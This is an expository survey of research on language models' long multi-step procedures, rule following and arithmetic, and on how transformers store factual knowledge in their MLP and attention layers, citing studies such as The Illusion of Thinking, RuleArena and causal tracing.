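Keeping track of intermediate results is a separate skill from calculating them. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) tests tracking on its own using MD5, a standard procedure that turns a file into a short fingerprint. Software tools do all the calculation, so the model, gpt-oss-120b, only has to call them in the right order and copy four exact values from one call to the next. The model was able to complete the procedure, which takes 196 calls, each dependent on the last. This shows that exact copying over a long run is possible, but not that it happens every time.

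### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about long procedures concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models handled small towers but began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy soon dropped to almost zero. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues called the drop in accuracy a collapse and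 took it as evidence of a basic limit on reasoning.

A collapse of this shape does not require any special explanation, because steady errors would produce one too. With an error rate of 1 per cent per move, the formula gives:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no errors (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73 |
| 6 | 63 | 53 |
| 7 | 127 | 28 |
| 8 | 255 | 8 |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003 |

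The point at which the models failed is harder to explain. If the error rate per move were constant, the first mistake in a long solution should come at about the same move regardless of the number of disks. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve. So the size of the puzzle affected the error rate per move as well as the number of moves.

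Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the experiments measured limits on output length. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 or 13 disks, and models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left together, and six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. He also asked several models to write a program that solves the tower with 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy, though he ran too few trials for a firm estimate.

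The objection about unsolvable puzzles was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases in a revised version. Output limits don't explain the main result, though. A solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and the first mistake typically came at around move 40. Lawsen acknowledged that the failures begin well below the limit and suggested that models stop early by choice, but stopping early would leave a correct, unfinished list, and these lists contained illegal moves. The programs are better evidence for his side because they show that the models could produce the method, though not that they could carry it out move by move.

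Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether output length explains the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks and often got stuck moving disks back and forth.

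The number of steps in a puzzle is a poor measure of its difficulty when a model must also find the procedure. Gemini solved the river-crossing puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat that holds four, which takes up to 200 moves, but had trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. Few sequences of moves solve the smaller puzzles, so the model has to search for one.

### Voting on every step

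One response to compounding errors is to correct them before they spread. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long reasoning tasks, argues that a model can carry out a task stably only if the task is split into parts. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split the task of moving a tower of 20 disks, which needs 1,048,575 moves, into the smallest possible parts.

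Their system makes a fresh call to the model for every move. Each call receives the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. The system repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability q, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

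qᵏ / (qᵏ + (1 − q)ᵏ)

For q = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, and the whole solution succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. With k = 2 it would succeed about 35 per cent of the time, and with only one answer per move it would almost never succeed. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per move.

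Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without special training in reasoning, with k = 3. The system completed the puzzle without error. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had also divided the tower into short stretches, but they did not use votes, and they built on Shojaee and colleagues' standard prompts, which give the rules of the puzzle but no strategy.

Voting on the final answer of a long run helps much less than voting on each step. Sinha and colleagues found only marginal gains from it. Based on the formula, this is probably because few final answers are right once most runs contain an error, whereas nearly all answers to a single step are right.

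The method works only if errors differ from one attempt to the next. In two runs on 10,000 sampled steps, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same step wrong twice, but in the full puzzle it repeatedly got some steps wrong, including one that took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce such shared errors, Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because long answers were wrong about 10 per cent of the time. Voting would not help with the sums that Llama 3.3 70B got wrong in all ten of Yan and colleagues' samples. Someone also has to supply the strategy and divide the task into steps.

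Models in 2026 have also contributed to research mathematics. Bolton and colleagues mention solutions to some of Paul Erdős's open problems and a proof that OpenAI announced for the Navier–Stokes problem. A model can contribute to such results and still be unreliable at arithmetic, because a search for a proof can discard many failed attempts and check the one that remains, while a long sum that a model writes out once goes unchecked.

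### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Some failures might come from the architecture rather than from errors in carrying out steps. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence. But each layer works on all token positions at once, so a single pass can carry out a long procedure if the work can be rearranged into a few rounds of parallel operations.

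Addition allows this, because a network could add the two digits in every column simultaneously instead of passing carries along one column at a time, as the schoolbook method does. To find the carry into a column, it could then check the nearest column to the right whose digits do not add up to 9. There is a carry only if those digits add up to 10 or more. In 149 + 256, the tens digits add up to 9 and the units digits add up to 15, so the hundreds column receives a carry. The same few rounds work for any number of columns. *AI-rithmetic* cites theoretical work that places basic arithmetic among the tasks that transformers can solve exactly.

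If each step of a procedure needs the previous result, it may not be possible to rearrange the steps to run in parallel. In that case, a long enough procedure needs more layers than the model has in a single pass. A failure alone doesn't show that a model has reached this limit. Models that answered directly managed at most six steps of Sinha and colleagues' running total, but that task can in theory be done in parallel, so six is a limit of those trained models and not of transformers in general.

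A chain of thought removes the limit on sequential steps by spreading them over many forward passes. Earlier proofs showed that a transformer with a chain of thought can imitate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, and so carry out any algorithm. But an algorithm that takes t steps on an ordinary computer may need on the order of t² tokens when carried out this way.

Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* that far fewer tokens are enough. For an input of length n, the number of tokens grows in proportion to t × log²(n + t), or t × log(n + t) if the program doesn't multiply, divide or take remainders. In their construction, the model writes down every change to the computer's memory as an address and a value. To read a stored value, it uses attention to find the most recent entry with the right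 address. Writing "carry 1" during column addition and reading it back in the next column is a simple case of this.

These are proofs that suitable weights exist. Li and colleagues choose the weights themselves and assume an idealised form of attention that picks out exactly the positions it needs. In one version, the network must also become wider as the input grows. Training can settle on a method that works for most of the training text but fails elsewhere. Changes to training can extend the range of inputs a model handles, as the column labels did in Barman and colleagues' experiment. However, the errors in *AI-rithmetic* show that ordinary training had not found a reliable method for addition, even though one fits within the architecture.

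## Stating a rule and applying it

Claude 3.5 Haiku could explain how to carry a digit, but it added 36 and 59 by another method. Stating a rule is different from using it, and both differ from recognising whether someone else has used it correctly. A child might recite how carrying works, mark a finished sum as right or wrong, or add up a shopping bill when nobody has mentioned carrying. These abilities usually go together in people, so teachers often test one and assume the others, but we need evidence before assuming the same of language models.

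### Carroll's regress

Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 why a stated rule does not apply itself. In his short dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", Achilles tries to make the Tortoise accept a simple argument:

- A: Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

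The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles therefore asks him to accept C, the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still not Z. He now wants a further statement, D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Every rule Achilles adds becomes another premise, and the argument never reaches Z.

The usual lesson of Carroll's argument is that a reasoner has to draw the conclusion, and adding another sentence is no substitute. Prompts have the same limitation. If a model can't follow written instructions for column addition, adding "now follow the instruction above" only gives it another sentence that it may be unable to act on. Instructions can still be very useful, because they can elicit abilities the model already gained in training. Carroll's argument doesn't establish how extensive those abilities are.

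### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use the concepts they define. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. They then asked each model to decide whether something was an example of a concept, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised the mistake.

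Mancoridis and colleagues use the name "Potemkin", after the villages that were only fake fronts, for a model that passes the questions we would use to check a person's understanding of a concept but still misunderstands it. Such questions work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give a wrong definition and write wrong haikus. Similarly, a teacher doesn't need to check whether a pupil means quus by "plus", because no pupil does. A model might have misunderstandings that no person has, in which case a correct definition is much weaker evidence that it understands the concept.

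The models defined concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The table shows how often they failed to apply a concept they had defined correctly.

| Model | Classifying | Producing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| All seven models | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

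The classification figures are twice the actual error rate. The researchers doubled it so that guessing, which gets half of the yes-or-no questions wrong, would score 1. A figure of 0.55 therefore means that about 28 per cent of the answers were wrong.

One could object that a single definition is too weak a test, since we would also want to see a student solve a few problems. Mancoridis and colleagues checked this by counting only concepts that a model had both defined and classified correctly several times. The model did only modestly better on further questions.

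Another objection is that people may find the tasks too hard as well. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. Scores from people on the same questions would be more convincing, especially for psychology, where the models had to judge posts from an online forum. Two people could define the sunk cost fallacy in the same words and still disagree about whether a post shows it. With rhymes, the problem is that a model processes text as tokens rather than sounds, so it may fail to find a rhyme even if it applies the definition properly.

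The paper also includes two automatic tests, which gave conflicting results for the same models. In the first, a model produced an example and later judged whether it was an example. In the second, the model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them and graded its own answers. Scaled so that 1 means guessing, Gemini 2.0 Flash's failure rate was 0.09 on the first test and 0.86 on the second, while GPT-4o's was 0.64 and 0.46. The tests therefore probably measure different things. A model can disagree with its own earlier answer because it misunderstood the concept, but also because it miscalculated or the question was unclear. There is good evidence that these models could define concepts better than they could apply them, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

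### Writing a formula and applying it

A formula states a rule more exactly than a definition does. Barman and colleagues took 214 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, and paired each with a problem that had the same structure but a different story and numbers. In one pair, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In the matching problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic parts, keeps back 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each.

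The model read the egg problem, with its quantities labelled a to d, and wrote a general formula. The correct formula is (a − b − c)d. In a separate call, the model received its own formula and the numbers from the laboratory problem, and had to calculate (347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = 3,485. The researchers also asked it to solve the laboratory problem directly.

Qwen3-32B solved 91.6 per cent of the new problems directly. It wrote a correct formula for 191 of the 214 original problems (89.3 per cent), and applying its formulas gave the right answer to 86.9 per cent of the new problems. Qwen3-8B did nearly as well as Qwen3-32B when solving the problems directly, at 90.2 per cent, but much worse when applying its formulas, at 72.0 per cent. Llama 3.1 70B wrote correct formulas for more than 85 per cent of the problems but reached the right answer only 59.3 per cent of the time.

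The researchers then raised the largest number in each new problem to 13 digits. Qwen3-32B's 191 correct formulas now led to only 90 correct answers, down from 181 with the original numbers, and Llama 3.1 70B's score fell to 2.3 per cent. But Qwen3-32B's direct score also fell, to 36.4 per cent, and it scored about the same when it had to write a formula (43.5 per cent) as when it only received the labelled numbers (45.3 per cent). Most of the drop therefore looks like the ordinary difficulty of calculating with long numbers, which was greater here because the researchers had switched off Qwen's reasoning mode.

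### Right answers without the supplied rule

Barman and colleagues also gave models a rule to follow in each of 500 geometry questions they wrote, such as checking whether x² + y² + z² = 1 to see if a point lies on a sphere of radius one. They checked the working behind every correct answer. Llama 3.1 70B answered 80.0 per cent of the questions correctly, and 69.0 per cent correctly with sound working. For OLMo 2 32B, the figures were 57.4 and 17.6 per cent. Half the questions had the answer "yes", so a model could score about 50 per cent by guessing.

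The gap was even larger in addition. The prompt gave a procedure for column addition and asked the model to record the remaining digits, the carry and the answer so far after every column. With five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right but followed the procedure correctly in only 24 of them. For 55900 + 40560, it gave the correct answer, 96460, although its written steps lead to 100000. Across all number lengths, it almost always removed the right digits after each column, but its carries were right only about half the time, no better than writing the same carry every time.

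Qwen3-32B must have found most of these sums in some other way. Even so, the procedure helped with long numbers. At 35 digits, the model got 39 per cent of sums right when given the procedure and 26 per cent when asked only for the answer. The other models usually did worse with the procedure than without it. An instruction can improve a model's answers even when the model does not follow it, so a higher score does not show that the model applied the rule.

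### Addition in base 9

The rules in these prompts agree with ordinary arithmetic, so a model can answer correctly without using them. Addition in an unusual base prevents this, and Wu and colleagues used it in 2023 to test whether models could depart from familiar arithmetic. In base 9, each column is worth nine times the one to its right. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that 7 + 5 in base 9 is 13, meaning one nine and three units.

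To add 27 and 35 in base 9, we start with the units. 7 + 5 is 13 in base 9, so we write 3 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 3 + 1 is 6, so the answer is 63. We can check this by converting to base 10, where 27 becomes 25, 35 becomes 32, and 63 becomes their sum, 57.

A model that answers 62 has probably added in base 10 out of habit, and one that answers 53 has probably forgotten the carry. A low score alone doesn't show which mistake the model made. The unfamiliar notation may also make every step harder, as with the letters Yan and colleagues used.

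Repeating a question can help distinguish slips from habitual errors, because slips vary from one attempt to the next. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave reasoning models 32 attempts at each of many problems in base 7 and base 10. They found that even when accuracy on the first attempt was similar, the share of problems solved at least once could differ greatly.

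A model may get the right answer without using the base-7 rule for carrying. In a sample reply printed in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), a model adds 66 and 50 in base 7 by converting them to 48 and 35 in base 10, adding these to get 83, and converting the sum back to 146. This method is valid, but it doesn't require carrying in base 7.

### Taxes, baggage fees and basketball trades

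Real regulations are harder because the model must also find the rules that apply. A model can fail by overlooking a rule, miscalculating with it, or letting a habit or something else in the prompt override it. *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) measured the first two failures separately. It put real rules on airline baggage, American income tax and basketball trades into the prompt, up to 20,000 tokens at a time, and asked 816 questions about particular cases. The table shows GPT-4o's percentages on the easiest questions, with no worked example in the prompt.

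| Subject | Needed rules that it used | Used rules that were relevant | Used rules applied correctly | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage | 61.6 | 100 | 86.2 | 2 |
| Basketball | 44.6 | 65.0 | not measured | 40 |
| Tax | 100 | 100 | 96.5 | 42 |

GPT-4o missed more than a third of the rules it needed for baggage fees. On the tax questions it found every rule, and its wrong answers came from mistakes in applying them. The basketball rules caused a further problem because many are similar and apply under slightly different conditions. These figures are approximate because the researchers used GPT-4o to identify the rules in each reply.

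Models most often overlooked rules that apply only in special cases. In one example, a bag was both overweight, which carries a $200 fee, and oversized, which carries a $30 fee. The airline charges only the higher fee, but the model added them and got $230. Zhou and colleagues count this as overlooking a rule, though the model may have added the fees out of habit, because adding up charges is normally correct. The cause of the error is clearer in a tax example, where the model chose the right rate but calculated 24 per cent of $146,144 as $35,094.56 instead of $35,074.56. Letting models run code helped considerably, but they still made many errors.

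Newer models do much better than those in the original tests, where the best model, o1-preview, got 119 of the 300 tax questions right without a worked example. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) reports scores of 209 for Haiku 5.5, 241 for GPT-6 Luna and 195 for Gemma 4 31B. Xiao and Cai also found a mistake in the program that produced the official answers. Taxpayers must enter zero on the form if a certain subtraction gives a negative number, but the program left this rule out, so the benchmark marked models wrong for following it. Correcting the mistake changed 27 answers and raised the scores to 224, 261 and 220.

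*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 questions on tax, baggage, immigration and housing rules. On problems chosen for their difficulty, no model got more than 44.4 per cent of the tax calculations right. When OpenAI's o3 wrote a program for each case, it got 90.8 per cent of the hard baggage questions right if it saw worked examples, but only 18.5 per cent if it didn't. The baggage rules were in the prompt both times. The examples may have shown o3 how to apply the rules, or just how to write a program that would run.

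A program can also give the correct answer without containing the right rule. Xiao and Cai examined a reference program in this benchmark for a case in which a taxpayer, Alice, supports her father, Bob. The law allows $2,000 for each of them. The program counted Bob twice and left out Alice, but still reached the correct total of $4,000.

Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *DAR*, let models look up passages of the law as needed. The best results improved, but weaker models often became worse at the calculations, which suggests that finding the rule is not the only difficulty.

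Other information in a prompt can also override a rule that a model is able to apply. Xiao and Cai gave three models 69 bankruptcy problems, which asked how much of a couple's property the law leaves unprotected from creditors. With only the rules and the facts, all three models got every problem right. The researchers then added intermediate results from an existing benchmark. In 65 of the problems, some of these results were wrong for the case described. Haiku 5.5 then got only 50 problems right, GPT-6 Luna 66 and Gemma 4 31B 65. With the intermediate results corrected, Haiku's score rose to 68, so the wrong figures had probably caused most of its errors. Gemma scored 64 even with the corrected figures, which suggests that correct extra numbers can also cause errors, although a difference this small could be chance.

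## How facts are stored in the weights

A model that names a person's birthplace without help from the prompt must rely on its weights. Most research on this has focused on the MLP layers, which contain about two-thirds of a transformer's weights. We now have a fairly good account of how an MLP layer could store facts and of the stages a model goes through to recall one, but nobody has yet read the facts directly from a language model's weights as we would from a table.

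### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested the reading of an MLP layer as a memory in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They wrote the layer's output for an input vector x as a sum:

output = Σᵢ g(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The keys kᵢ are the pattern detectors in the layer's first matrix, and the values vᵢ are the corresponding rows of the second. x · kᵢ is large when x points in nearly the same direction as the key, and g sets negative matches to zero. The layer then adds up all the values, each weighted by how well its key matched, whereas a dictionary lookup returns only one entry.

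The model they studied had 16 layers with 4,096 keys in each, and its training text came from Wikipedia. They picked ten keys per layer at random and found the 25 passages that activated each key most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in each key's passages and found at least one for every key. Most patterns in the lower layers concerned wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes", while more of those in the upper layers concerned meaning, such as passages about television shows.

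The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues checked whether each value's top-scoring word was the next word in the passage that best matched its key. The two words almost never matched in the first ten layers, and in the upper layers they matched for up to 3.5 per cent of key-value pairs, compared with 0.0004 per cent expected by chance. A typical input also activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the keys in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the whole layer's top-scoring word was not the top-scoring word of any single value.

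A layer's output usually combines hundreds of values, so we shouldn't expect to find one neuron for each fact. The patterns that keys responded to were also much broader than facts, since a key that responds to television shows does not record anything about a particular show.

### A memory with three facts

A simpler memory leaves out g and uses a single matrix. With the vectors written as columns, it stores three facts as

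W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ

Here vkᵀ is the table of products of every entry of v with every entry of k, the same operation that Smolensky used to bind words to roles. Multiplying W by a vector x gives

Wx = v₁(k₁ · x) + v₂(k₂ · x) + v₃(k₃ · x)

Suppose the facts are the capitals of France, Italy and Japan, and the value vectors for Paris, Rome and Tokyo have length one and are at right angles to each other. If the keys for the three countries are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), multiplying W by the key for France gives 1 × Paris + 0 × Rome + 0 × Tokyo, which is exactly the vector for Paris. The keys for Italy and Japan likewise give exactly the vectors for Rome and Tokyo.

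Now suppose each key has only two entries, and the keys are (1, 0) for France, (0.8, 0.6) for Italy and (0, 1) for Japan. At most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so some of the three keys must overlap. The table shows how much of each capital's vector the output contains.

| Input | Paris | Rome | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| France (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Italy (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
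| Japan (0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| France, slightly off (0.9, 0.4) | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.40 |

The right capital still ranks first for each exact key, but the overlap adds unwanted amounts of the others, an effect called interference. Paris scores only 0.20 higher than Rome, so a small error in the input is enough to make the memory return Rome for France.

A different matrix can sometimes remove the interference. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as a memory of this type. It uses least squares to find the matrix that best fits all the facts at once. If no key is a weighted sum of the others, this matrix recalls every fact exactly, even when the keys overlap. In the two-entry example, the key for Italy is 0.8 times the key for France plus 0.6 times the key for Japan. A matrix that returned exactly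 Paris for France and Tokyo for Japan would therefore return 0.8 × Paris + 0.6 × Tokyo for Italy, which makes Paris the answer.

In this version, the key is the activity of all the neurons in the layer, not the pattern that one neuron detects. Each fact is spread over many weights, each of which also helps store many other facts.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues also looked for the places where a trained model recalls facts. They used GPT-2 XL and 1,000 factual statements, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs:

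1. In the clean run, the model reads the statement normally, and the researchers save all its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the token vectors of "The Space Needle", which makes the model likely to get the city wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved vector, at one token position and one layer.

The effect of the restored vector is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. A large effect means this vector carries much of the information that the noise destroyed.

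On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring the contributions of the MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring those of attention recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

Meng and colleagues also restored vectors while keeping the MLP layers at that token in their corrupted state. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. This suggests the middle MLP layers turn the subject's name into information about the subject. But a vector can carry information that did not come from that layer's weights, so tracing is less direct evidence of where the weights store a fact. Meng and colleagues also changed facts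 by editing the weights of one of these middle layers, but Hase and colleagues later found that edits can succeed in layers where tracing does not place the fact.

### From a name to an attribute

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give the fullest account of the stages of recall in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (completed with "Apple").

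The model first has to assemble the subject's name. One of the names in the study, Pietro Mennea, takes four tokens (Piet, ro, Men and nea), none of which identifies the sprinter on its own. Within the name, only the last position can receive information from all the others. Beckmann describes an idealised case in which attention copies "Michael" to the position of "Jordan" and an MLP layer combines them into a direction that represents Michael Jordan. The same layer can then add directions for basketball and the Chicago Bulls.

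In the next stage, the early MLP layers add information about the subject. Geva, Bastings and colleagues converted the vector at the last token of the subject's name into scores for the vocabulary and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For Joe Montana, these included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". They then measured what share of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In GPT-2 XL, the share was 4 per cent for the average of the name's original token vectors and close to 50 per cent in the upper layers. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position reduced the share by about 88 per cent, while switching off attention there reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

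This measure counts related words rather than facts. The top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The vector seems to hold loose associations from which the model still has to select an answer.

Meanwhile, the last position of the prompt collects the relation, "is owned by". The researchers showed this by blocking that position's attention to chosen tokens over several neighbouring layers. Blocking attention to the words outside the name lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 per cent. Blocking attention to the name lowered it by up to 60 per cent. This second effect came in later layers, so the relation arrives before the information about the subject.

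In the last stage, attention extracts the requested attribute. For 68 per cent of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer added a vector to the last position, and that vector's highest-scoring token was the model's answer. The MLP layers did this for 31 per cent. The answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention did much more than copy the subject's top-ranked token.

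Attention heads also seem to store some facts. In 30 per cent of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39 per cent in GPT-J, the researchers found a head whose weights linked the subject to the answer. These figures are approximate because the researchers applied the heads' weights to the original token vectors instead of the vectors the heads receive. Still, they are strong evidence that not all the facts are in the MLP layers.

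The roles of MLP and attention layers may differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLP layers are key to recall in GPT-type models, while recall in Qwen models depends more on attention. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes several separate mechanisms whose contributions add up. For instance, one might raise the scores of company names in general, while another raises the scores of anything connected with Beats Music, so "Apple" gets the highest total.

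### Decoding the lookup

These experiments show which layers add information about a subject, but not how the neurons in those layers do it. Neel Nanda, who had led the work on addition modulo 113, tried to answer this with a team at Google DeepMind. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) studies a narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays.

Researchers reduced the part of a pretrained model that looks up an athlete's sport to five MLP layers. The input was the sum of the token vectors for the athlete's name, and the output was a vector from which the sport could be read linearly. This reduced model got 86 per cent of a filtered set of athletes right. The researchers then tried to explain how its neurons produced the answers. They ruled out some simple hypotheses but considered the ambitious version of the project mostly a failure.

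One obstacle is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Each name then activates many neurons, which also respond to many unrelated names. We can't tell what one neuron contributes to a fact without knowing what the others add or cancel.

The task itself may make athletes' sports harder to decode than a rule, even though the whole list would fit in a small table. In addition modulo 113, researchers could recognise the network's intermediate results as cosines and sines because these follow from the structure of the problem. An athlete's name has almost no structure that determines the sport. The layers can group names in any way that eventually separates the basketball players from the others, and these groups need not mean anything to people.

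### How much a model can store

Researchers can measure how much factual information a model holds, in bits, without decoding the facts. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Picking a birthplace from 1,024 equally likely towns takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on artificial facts so they could calculate how much information the data contained. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), they found that models can store up to about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. This held even when each weight took up only 8 bits.

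At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights can hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. The birthplaces of a million people, at 10 bits each, would need 10 million bits. That is 5 million weights, less than 0.1 per cent of the model. The model would actually need more weights than this because it must also learn the names.

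In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained GPT-type models of different sizes on random sequences, which have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. If the same rate holds for a model with 7 billion weights, it can store about 25 billion bits.

The two figures measure different things, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) presents 3.6 as a refinement of the earlier estimate. Morris and colleagues count anything that makes memorised sequences easier to predict, so a model that has narrowed the next token down to two possibilities has stored information even if it can't identify the right one. Allen-Zhu and Li measure facts that a model has learned from text and can use in other tasks. Unsurprisingly, a model can hold more raw data than usable facts.

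Neither number applies to every model and every kind of data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per weight for very small transformers that memorised random labels. A model also needs repeated exposure to facts to fill its capacity. Lu and colleagues estimated that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. A 7-billion-weight model may therefore have plenty of room for a birthplace but fail to store it because the training text mentioned it too rarely.

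### Building a fact store without training

If each of F facts has V possible answers, there are Vᶠ possible combinations of answers, and specifying one takes F × log₂ V bits. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must therefore grow at least in proportion to F log V. Experiments suggest that trained models achieve this rate, but earlier theories of how an MLP layer stores facts could not explain why.

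In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) calculated the weights of an MLP directly from a list of facts. In a post about the work, *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, they contrast this with the "forensic" approach of examining the neurons of a large trained model.

Their MLP first maps each key to a short code, then expands the code into a vector that scores highest with the right answer. To calculate each entry of the code, they choose one matrix at random and find a second by solving a set of linear equations, one per fact. Each entry therefore takes a number of weights proportional to F. The length of the code only has to grow with log V, so a million possible answers need a code about twice as long as a thousand do. The total number of weights thus grows as F log V, which matches the lower limit as long as the answer vectors aren't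 too tightly clustered.

In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a method closer to the three-fact memory above. A Hebbian memory is a sum of vkᵀ terms. Before storing each key, they pass it through two random matrices and multiply the two results entry by entry. This approximately squares the overlap between any two keys, so small overlaps almost vanish. The overlap of 0.8 between France and Italy becomes about 0.64, and an overlap of 0.1 becomes about 0.01.

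Garcia and colleagues call the gap between the right answer and its closest competitor the margin. For keys and values that point in random directions, they prove that the smallest margin is at least

1 − C √(F log F / (m d))

where m is the number of neurons, d is the length of the vectors and C is a constant. The 1 comes from the requested fact, and the square root is the interference from all the others. To keep the margin positive, m × d has to grow in proportion to F log F. The number of weights is proportional to m × d, so this memory also grows at the optimal rate when there are as many possible answers as facts.

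These constructions explain how the required size grows, but they don't fully explain why trained MLPs need so few weights. Dugan and colleagues' MLPs need about 20 times as many weights as trained ones to store the same facts, and the best version by Garcia and colleagues needs 6 to 10 times as many.

An MLP must also work inside a transformer, where attention passes it slightly inaccurate keys. Garcia and colleagues found that a transformer recalled the facts reliably only when the margin was clearly above zero. The last row of the table of capitals shows the problem. When Dugan and colleagues adjusted their MLPs to hold more facts, the MLPs became more sensitive to small changes in their input and harder for the transformer to use.

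When a transformer's facts are stored in one MLP, we can replace them all at once. Dugan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on sentences about books and their authors. They stored the facts in an MLP whose weights they kept fixed during training. When they swapped in an MLP that held different facts, the transformer gave the new facts more than 99 per cent of the time without further training, and its loss on other words rose by about 3 per cent.

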